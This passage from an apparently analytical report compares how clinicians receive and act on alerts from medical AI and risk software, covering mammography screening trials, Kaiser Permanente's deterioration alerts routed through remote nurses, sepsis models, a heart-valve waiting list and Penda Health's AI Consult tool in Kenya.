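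To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group. The adjustment changed the results considerably:

| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | about 8% more |
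| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The AI group had clearly more recalls before adjustment, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the statistical correction. The correction may well be right, because the radiologists who used the AI most may have been those who recall many women anyway. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a check in which the AI should have had no effect, and found a difference in detection of only 0.8%, though with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%.

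The remaining weakness is that the adjustment used only two categories, normal and not normal. Radiologists may have moved the most worrying untagged scans to their usual software. If so, the control group still contained more women with cancer after the adjustment. The study would then understate how many extra cancers the AI helped to find, but overstate how well the AI avoided recalls.

The extra detections in PRAIM also look less valuable than those in MASAI. Detection of cancers confined to the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some of the confined cancers would have become invasive, but others would have done no harm.

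### What each design can prove

| | MASAI | AITIC | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings in the clinician | Every scan gets one reader; a score of 10 brings a second | A score of 8 or more | Every scan gets two readers; an alert follows if one clears a highly suspicious scan |
| What the clinician receives | The scan and its score, then any marks | The scan, with AI support | The scan, with a tag if it looks normal, then any alert |
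| Who answers | One or two radiologists | Two radiologists | The radiologist who cleared the scan, then a consensus conference |
| How fast | Not specified | Not specified | As soon as the alert appears |
| If nobody answers | Not specified; if the software fails, two radiologists read the scan | Not specified | The radiologist has to accept or reject the alert |

MASAI gives the strongest evidence about outcomes for women, because it randomly assigned them to screening with or without AI support and followed both groups for two years. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read, which ruled out the kind of choice that distorted PRAIM. However, they knew which group they were reading for, which may have affected how carefully they read. The trial supports replacing the second reader for most scans, but it provides no evidence about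 leaving scans unread.

AITIC addresses unread scans directly. Because each woman served as her own comparison, the trial could detect differences with fewer participants and count individual cancers that one strategy found and the other missed. The same design prevents it from measuring interval cancers, the main outcome of MASAI. Standard reading found the 11 cancers in the low-risk scans, so those women were diagnosed before the cancers could become interval cancers. The trial therefore cannot show how much harm a delayed diagnosis would have done if those scans had gone unread.

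PRAIM provides weaker evidence about cause and effect, but it was the largest and most varied of the three studies. It involved 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine, and it shows how radiologists use such software when they choose whether to use it. It also showed that radiologists switch programs halfway through their list, which a trial with strict instructions would probably not have revealed. PRAIM cannot show whether the alert works better than marks that are visible from the start, because no group had such marks.

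Recalls rose in AITIC but apparently not in PRAIM, possibly because Vara's alert appeared only after a radiologist had cleared the scan, which limits how often the software can prompt a false suspicion. But the studies also used different software and took place in countries with different recall practices. A trial would have to compare the two arrangements directly to determine whether the alert's timing explains the difference.

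All three studies tested software that has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that Transpara 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024, whereas MASAI and AITIC used version 1.7. Vara's makers updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. Newer versions may well find more cancers, but a score of 7 from one version does not necessarily indicate the same cancer risk as a 7 from another.

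### Who answers for an unread scan

In MASAI and PRAIM, a radiologist took responsibility for every result. Gommers told ecancer that the Swedish results do not support replacing health professionals, because the method still needs at least one radiologist. AITIC's strategy would have produced 19,917 clear results without a radiologist. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that AITIC's researchers want further studies of the legal and safety questions this raises. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and legal implications assessed, followed by guidelines that define when AI can replace human double reading.

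Official advice is more cautious than the trials. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines suggested using AI to support double reading but suggested against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI, as MASAI did for about 92% of its scans. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. Italian medical societies have moved closer to MASAI's approach. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that their nonbinding advice allows AI to be used to select which scans get one reader and which get two, but says AI should not replace the second radiologist.

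In Germany, PRAIM's senior author, Alexander Katalinic, thinks dropping human double reading is justifiable when radiologists use AI, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The impartial members of the G-BA (2025), the committee that decides what German public health insurance covers, cited adding AI to double reading as an example of the technical developments becoming more important for screening. Britain's EDITH trial will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out where AI fits best, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*

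A programme that leaves scans unread by radiologists should be liable to a woman whose cancer it misses, under the earlier principle that each party should be liable for what it controls. The programme chose the threshold for leaving scans unread, and the woman had no say in it and no radiologist to ask.

Treating every missed cancer as proof of fault would be unreasonable. If AITIC's results held in a programme screening a million women, about 350 would have a cancer that standard reading would have found but that was missed because nobody read their scan. The AI strategy would miss roughly another 400 cancers that standard reading would have found, but it would find about 1,700 that standard reading missed. The 350 women could point to a specific decision to leave their scans unread, while most of the 1,700 would never know that standard reading would have missed their cancer. A programme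 that considers only complaints and lawsuits will therefore be too reluctant to leave scans unread, even where doing so saves lives.

A fairer test of fault is whether the programme kept checking that its threshold worked. Random audits are too slow for errors this rare, and a 5% sample of AITIC's low-risk scans would probably have missed all 11 cancers. A programme would also need to match its unread scans against cancer registries, which takes years. It would need to test each software update on old scans with known outcomes before letting it clear new ones.

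Women are also recalled because of symptoms they report themselves. These accounted for 169 of the 1,110 recalls (15%) in MASAI's AI-supported group. A lump that a woman can feel may not show on her mammogram, and the software would then give the scan a low score. A programme that leaves low-risk scans unread therefore needs a separate trigger for reported symptoms, with a clinician who reads those reports whatever the score.

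## Hospital early warnings passed through remote nurses

A patient on a hospital ward can become dangerously ill within hours, whereas a screening mammogram can wait days for a reader. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, uses software in its 21 Northern California hospitals to predict which ward patients are about to deteriorate. When a patient's risk is high, the software alerts an off-site nurse, who decides whether to call the hospital. This is meant to spare ward staff unnecessary calls, but the nurse may also dismiss an alert about a patient who needs help.

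### From the risk score to the doctor

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe the programme, which Kaiser calls the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, a fairly simple statistical model scores each ward patient using laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and time in hospital. The score estimates the chance that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. An alert then passes through several people:

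1. The software alerts the remote nurses when a patient's risk reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients.
2. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and, if the danger looks real, contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, whose job is to help patients who get worse outside intensive care.
3. The two nurses review the case together. The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
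4. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The remote nurse goes on checking the chart to make sure that the hospital has followed the procedure.

The rapid-response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and record what happened. According to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), nurses have consistently complied more than 90% of the time. The three-hour limit is reasonable when the warning comes up to 12 hours ahead, though it would be far too slow for a cardiac arrest.

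The filter needs a lot of staff. AHRQ says each hospital needs 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, which at 40 hours a week keeps one nurse on duty around the clock, with no allowance for holidays. These nurses have no regular patients. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two a day at each hospital. That is more than 11 hours of a rapid-response nurse's time per alert, not counting the remote nurses' time, though some of those hours go to visiting high-risk patients who have not set off an alert.

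### Why ward staff do not see the scores

When Kaiser first tried the system at two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their screens, updated every six hours. Kaiser removed the scores from view before expanding to the other 19 hospitals, to limit alert fatigue. In an earlier study at another institution, ward nurses had largely ignored National Early Warning Scores that software calculated automatically, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed.

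A drawback of hiding the scores from bedside nurses is that they can't connect a high score with signs that aren't in the chart, such as a patient's new confusion or grey skin. The remote nurse knows only what someone has written down. Kaiser's procedure partly makes up for this by sending the rapid-response nurse to the bedside, but only if the remote nurse calls.

Ward staff also have to find the patients whom the software misses. At Kaiser's threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 49%, so about half of the patients who deteriorate do so without an alert. By comparison, common early warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of such events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*.

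### Fewer deaths, for reasons nobody can separate

Kaiser introduced the programme at the 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold after the programme had started at that hospital with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the programme started. For the second group, they calculated afterwards when the software would have sent an alert.

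Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died at hospitals where the programme was running and 20.4% at those where it was not. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, existing trends and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Patients also left hospital sooner and were less likely to need intensive care. Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme avoided three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, or 520 a year, although applying that rate to the roughly 153,000 yearly stays gives about 460.

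Unadjusted mortality was lower after the switch at all 19 hospitals, so a few unusual hospitals do not explain the result. But the analysis may slightly overstate the programme's benefit because it counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. Most of these patients were probably in the programme's group, since all 19 hospitals were using the programme by the end of the study.

The larger problem is that each hospital received the model at the same time as remote nurses, rapid-response nurses who had no other patients, staff training, and standard procedures for rescue and palliative care. A well-staffed team that visited the sickest patients every few hours might have saved as many lives without any software. Or the model might have produced most of the benefit, and the remote nurses might have added nothing or even led to some deaths.

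Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in care that might explain the lower mortality, but found no clinically significant differences in treatments, in how often staff measured vital signs, or in patients' wishes about resuscitation. They could not tell exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when. They therefore accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture may have been responsible.

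The patients who never set off an alert provide a partial check on that explanation. Their mortality was only 3% lower after a hospital went live, and the difference could be due to chance, so a change that helped all patients equally would explain little of the 16% reduction. A change that mainly helped very sick patients could explain more of it, and new rapid-response nurses would probably have that effect even if the alerts were useless.

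Measuring the effect of each part would have required introducing the parts separately. Kaiser could have hired the rapid-response nurses at every hospital first, then switched on the alerts at randomly chosen hospitals. To test the remote nurses, it could have sent a random half of alerts straight to the rapid-response nurse. In the actual rollout, only the first three hospitals went live in a random order, and Escobar and colleagues had neither the technical means nor permission to randomise individual patients.

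Later publications have mostly described how the programme runs. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, a systematic review, covers a 2022 report by Martinez and colleagues on all 21 hospitals. It describes the work as a quality improvement project that supported standard procedures for rapid-response teams. AHRQ's 2023 profile takes its mortality figures from the original study. The main evidence that the programme saves lives therefore still comes from patients treated before March 2019.

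### Sepsis alerts and their false alarms

Most hospitals that use such software have no remote nurses, and many send alerts directly to the clinicians treating the patient. The best-known software of this kind predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2021 validation in 38,455 hospital stays found that the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

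Epic released a new version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own patients. The new version did better than the old one in all four. With the threshold set to detect 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

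Those percentages count each patient once, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. If each prediction is counted separately, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, though most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Wong and colleagues suggest having a bedside nurse or a team discussion sort the alerts, which is close to what Kaiser's nurses do.

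But a filter as slow as Kaiser's might not work for sepsis. For the patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning before they met the criteria for sepsis was 10.3 hours in one health system and 1.9 hours in another. In the second system, a nurse who took the full three hours would usually respond after the patient had met the criteria. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

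The validation tested the predictions, not whether patients lived longer. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model when Wong and colleagues wrote.

### Trials and evaluations of direct alerts

In one randomised trial, showing warning scores directly to the clinical team, without remote nurses screening them first, appeared to save lives. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) reports that 74 units in four American hospitals were randomly assigned to use a new warning system or continue usual care. The software looks for patterns in nurses' notes and records, because nurses who are worried about a patient tend to write more about them. Every nurse and doctor on the team sees a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The icon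 does not interrupt their work, and the hospitals kept their existing escalation rules.

Among 60,893 hospital stays, 181 patients died in the units with the icon and 265 in the others. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower in the units with the icon. But the analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event, so it did not count deaths that came after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Such transfers were 25% more likely in the units with the icon. Earlier transfer may be how the system saved lives, but the additional transfers may also have left more deaths uncounted in those units, so the true reduction could be smaller than 36%.

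Nurses' worry is part of what CONCERN's software measures, and the result goes to the whole team. At Kaiser, by contrast, the software makes its prediction and a nurse then decides whether to tell anyone at the hospital.

Direct alerts can also work with much simpler software. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues randomised when each of 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia would start electronic screening for sepsis. NEJM Journal Watch reports that an alert, which staff had to acknowledge, went to the patient's own nurse and doctor when at least two of three basic signs were abnormal. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*.

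RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, takes a third route, sending alerts from another Epic model straight to rapid-response teams instead of to the ward or a remote nurse. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the system was introduced, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. At that level of mortality, an 18% drop in odds is roughly a 14% drop in risk, close to Kaiser's 16%. The study's senior author credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself, and Escobar and colleagues likewise could not credit their model alone.

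The similar reductions in New Jersey and California suggest that hospitals can get much of the benefit without remote nurses. The comparison is rough because neither study randomised patients, and the two groups had different illnesses and staff. Mortality also does not measure how many needless calls the teams in New Jersey had to answer.

Other evaluations have found less benefit. In 2026, *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* reported that deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four English hospital groups it covered after they introduced digital screening. After adjustment for existing trends and patient mix, the fall was significantly linked to the alerts at only one. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a 2025 paper on 718,000 patients, found a significant reduction in two of the three groups that had introduced screening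 tools. One of those tools used paper forms, which may partly explain the different counts.

Comparing mortality before and after new software can mislead, as the English results show, because hospital deaths may already be falling. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, covers devices that continuously monitor ward patients and raise an alarm. Of the 12 studies in the review that measured mortality, seven found no significant change. In an older randomised trial that Escobar and colleagues describe, alerts shortened hospital stays but changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care.

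Alerts can fail because nobody has to act on them. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a year-long trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest, in which clinicians did not have to respond to alerts. They reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours after only 48% of 2,906 alerts. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients who got a response, but the comparison is weak because the groups were not randomised and a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little time to receive a response first. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial of such alerts. Some of its authors work for the software's maker.

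Hospitals also disagree about what counts as a good result. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alert at Stanford Hospital that prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist. It reports a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome that included calls to the rapid-response team. In New Jersey, those calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, and the researchers saw the rise as part of the system's success. More calls may mean that staff are finding sick patients earlier or that they are treating them too late on the ward, so the number of calls alone is a poor measure of how well a trigger works.

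### The heart-valve waiting list

*Safety and effectiveness of remote monitoring and prioritization of patients* (Kelshiker, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on what can be lost when an extra layer of people is added. It followed 200 patients in London, with an average age of 81, who were waiting for a new aortic valve inserted through a blood vessel. Some were likely to die before their turn came. The triggers were fixed rules about symptoms, not AI, but the chain of people resembled Kaiser's.

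Each week, patients answered questions about their symptoms online or by telephone. General nurses at a monitoring hub reviewed worrying answers within 24 or 48 hours, depending on severity. If the symptoms had worsened since the week before, the hub passed the patient to a specialist heart-valve nurse. The specialist nurse could reassure the patient, arrange an urgent appointment with a senior doctor, bring the operation forward or arrange admission to hospital.

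The hub escalated 120 of the 200 patients, and the specialist nurses escalated 53 of those. Eight patients died while waiting. The hub had escalated all eight, so its sensitivity for death was 100%. The specialist nurses' sensitivity was 57%, and they had only reassured three of the patients who died. The 57% matches four deaths out of seven, probably because the calculation left out a patient who died while waiting for the senior doctor's review. Counting that patient as escalated would give five out of eight, or 63%.

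Because so few patients died, the 95% confidence interval for the specialist nurses is wide, from 25% to 84%. The hub's perfect score is also less impressive because it escalated 60% of all patients. It found 67% of those who later had an unplanned hospital admission, only slightly more than the 60% expected if it had picked the same number of patients at random.

The specialist nurses may also have escalated more than 57% of the patients who were in mortal danger. If they prevented a death by bringing a patient's operation forward, that patient counts as a needless escalation. If they had saved four patients this way, for example, they would have escalated eight of the 11 who were in mortal danger, or 73%. Any study that measures a trigger while staff are acting on it has this problem. Kaiser's 49% may be less affected if it comes from the records used to build the model, which mostly predate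 the programme.

Escalation often came too late or achieved too little. Two of the five patients whom the specialist nurses sent straight to hospital died. After a senior doctor reviewed a patient and brought the operation forward, the median wait was still 35 days. The monitored patients had no fewer deaths, emergency visits or unplanned admissions than similar patients from before the monitoring began, though Kelshiker and colleagues point out that the waiting list had grown in the meantime.

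| | Kaiser's programme | CONCERN | Heart-valve waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings in the clinician | A 12-hour risk of 8% or more | A coloured icon for every patient, updated hourly | Symptoms that worsen from one week to the next |
| What the clinician receives | The alert and chart, then a nurse's call | The icon, with details on request | The patient's answers |
| Who answers | Remote nurse, rapid-response nurse, then doctor | Any nurse or doctor on the patient's team | Hub nurse, specialist nurse, then senior doctor |
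| How fast | Within three hours | No limit | Hub review within 24 or 48 hours |
| If nobody answers | The remote nurse checks the chart and can follow up | The hospital's usual escalation rules apply | Not specified; patients should call emergency services if they need urgent help |

### How sensitivities multiply

A patient gets help only if every layer passes the case on. The sensitivity of the whole chain is therefore the product of the sensitivities of its layers:

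*s* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

Each term is the share of real cases that a layer passes on, out of those that reach it, so the formula holds even if the layers tend to make the same mistakes. For deaths on the waiting list, the product is 100% × 57%, or 57%. For unplanned admissions, it is 67% × 57%, or 38%, so the chain missed more than half of them.

No layer can recover a case that an earlier one has dropped, so adding layers can only reduce sensitivity if everything else stays the same. The benefit is fewer needless escalations. Suppose that 100 ward patients are going to deteriorate and that the software flags 49 of them, as Kaiser's does, along with 200 patients who will be fine. Each nurse then passes on 90% of the real cases and 40% of the others:

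| | Patients who will deteriorate | Other patients | Share of cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 49 | 200 | 20% |
| Remote nurse passes on | 44 | 80 | 35% |
| Rapid-response nurse passes on | 40 | 32 | 56% |

The doctor hears about 72 patients instead of 249, and more than half of them need help. But the doctor never hears about nine patients whom the software correctly flagged. If the doctor acts on 90% of the real cases that are passed on, 36 of the original 100 patients get help in time.

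Whether the nurses help depends on how often doctors would act on unfiltered alerts. If doctors acted on every real alert among the 249, direct alerts would help 49 patients, including 13 whom the nurses' filtering would miss. If doctors acted on only 48% of the real alerts, the response rate in the cardiac arrest trial, direct alerts would help about 24. In this example, the nurses help more patients than direct alerts do whenever doctors would act on fewer than 73% of the real alerts sent to them directly. The 48% figure includes false alerts that clinicians may have been right to ignore, so the response rate for real cases was probably higher.

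A filter also lets a hospital use a more sensitive threshold, because the extra false alerts go to people whose job is to sort them. If Kaiser lowered its threshold until the software flagged 65 of the 100 patients, and each later layer still passed on 90%, 47 would get help instead of 36. But more false alerts could make the nurses less careful.

Kaiser's software calculates a new score every hour, and the remote nurses continue to follow patients after an alert, so a patient whom a nurse wrongly sets aside in the morning may get another look in the afternoon. The heart-valve patients also had repeated chances to get an urgent response, since they answered questions every week, but three of those who died had never received more than reassurance.

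Some hospitals reduce the losses by passing warnings through fewer layers. Duke University Hospital's software pages the charge nurse of its patient response team directly, about 8.7 times a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI). The page gives the patient's record number, bed, risk category and the time of the calculation, so the nurse still has to find out why the risk is high. A hospital with remote nurses could page a charge nurse directly about its highest scores and have the remote nurses review only the doubtful ones.

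Kaiser's main study does not report how many alerts the remote nurses decided not to pass on, or how many of the patients involved later deteriorated. Without both numbers, nobody can calculate the sensitivity of the nurses' screening. A hospital that copies the programme could get them from its own records by checking what happened to each patient in the 12 hours after a nurse decided not to call.

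## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is a program that checks clinicians' work at primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It analyses what the clinician types during a consultation and sorts any problem it finds by severity. Only the most severe level forces the clinician to stop and look. Unlike Kaiser's system, AI Consult doesn't have remote nurses who decide which alerts are worth a doctor's time.

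Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, built AI Consult on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with computing credits and technical advice from OpenAI. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who was treating a four-month-old boy for what she thought was a cold. An alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

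### From a button to an interruption

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They used it in 4% of consultations at first and 47% eight months later, according to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*. The paper warns that overconfident clinicians will not ask for help.

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of the consultations in which clinicians did ask for advice. The clinicians' first notes contained a safety concern in 547 of them, and clinicians removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of those (22%) after seeing the advice. The software gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 67 (58%). They followed none of it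 in the other 42%, a catch rate similar to those in the experiments with flawed AI output.

A later check of the most serious cases may explain part of this difference. Many were judgement calls, and in most cases the software had failed to object to a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. Following that kind of advice takes no effort because the clinician doesn't have to change the plan, as good advice usually requires. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

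Penda's own audit of 100 consultations had found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about one in 3,000. The two reviews must have applied different standards or covered very different consultations.

The second version of AI Consult, from January 2025, runs automatically. It checks the record whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.

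| | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing; opening the advice is optional |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

The clinician makes the final decision at every alert level, and can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. The alert in Njeri's case was yellow, so she could have left it unopened.

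Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward taking it back. The German mammography software can wait until a radiologist has cleared a scan because nobody has told the woman the result at that point.

Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda reduced them by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of when to use each colour. Leaving out vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, still triggered a red alert.

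### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to these clinicians with 18,990 visits to the other clinicians, for whom the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

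During the first month, an induction period, clinicians had initial training but no further encouragement. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. OpenAI's account of the project, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), attributes this partly to clinicians not knowing how important the red alerts were.

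Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found practical reasons too. The software had become slow when many people used it at once, so advice arrived late. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians to type during the visit.

From March, Penda also appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a local champion, who showed colleagues how to use the tool and gave weekly feedback. Training sessions covered real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert. Managers told each clinician what share of their visits ended in red and how they ranked against their peers, and publicly recognised those who did well.

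| | With alerts, at the start | With alerts, at the end | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a red alert at the first check | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits that ended in red | 35–40% | 20% | about 40% |

By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were resolving roughly 40% of the problems it first flagged in red, compared with perhaps 10% to 20% at the start. They also made fewer mistakes that triggered red alerts, which suggests they had learned from earlier ones. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, so the coaching did not work for everyone.

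The reductions in errors, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were mostly larger after the coaching began:

| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

Error rates were high in both groups. The results imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% of visits with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without it and 29% with it.

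The fall in unresolved alerts suggests that managing the software differently made it more effective, because the rate hardly changed among clinicians who could not see the alerts. But Penda also changed the software during the first month, making it faster and less likely to give pointless alerts, so some of the improvement may be due to engineering. The difference in diagnosis and treatment between the two periods is also small enough to be due to chance. Only clinicians with AI Consult received feedback on their alerts, so the later results reflect the combined effect of software and coaching. A study that gave everyone the same coaching on their records could have separated the two.

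Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts is risky because some red alerts are wrong. One clinician complained of getting them for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting too much to keep tablets down. The best tenth of clinicians reached a rate of zero, which is desirable only if every red alert should lead to a change.

Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. That is roughly an hour of extra consultation time for each diagnostic error avoided, though the same hour would also avoid about 1.3 treatment errors.

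Patients whose clinicians had AI Consult did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure the effect on patients' health followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

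Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, and treatment may have failed more often there.

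The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult makes patients better. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that its effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is still possible. They had designed the trial to detect whether AI Consult halved the failure rate, an ambitious target for software that clinicians can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, nearly 15 times as many as were in the trial.

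Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when clinicians had AI Consult. The model cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits seen in the rollout may be avoidable.

The same panel judged 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28% of cases. This suggests that how clinicians responded to the red alerts was a bigger problem than the quality of the alerts.

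The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to use the advice. Coaching like that in the rollout might have produced a larger effect, though the rollout did not detect a benefit to patients either. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended, in the same company, so some clinicians in its control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks. They may have remembered what they learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

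### OpenAI's part in the evidence

OpenAI paid for the rollout study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. All but one of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, and both organisations had an interest in a good result. The physicians did not know the study's purpose, which protects against deliberate favouritism in the ratings but not against biased choices in the analysis.

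The later trial answers this objection better. The Gates Foundation funded it, and Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication. They add that Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered support. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, so the trial was not wholly independent. Still, a different panel also found better diagnoses and treatment plans, so OpenAI's involvement probably did not produce the improvement in ratings.

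### Better care or better notes

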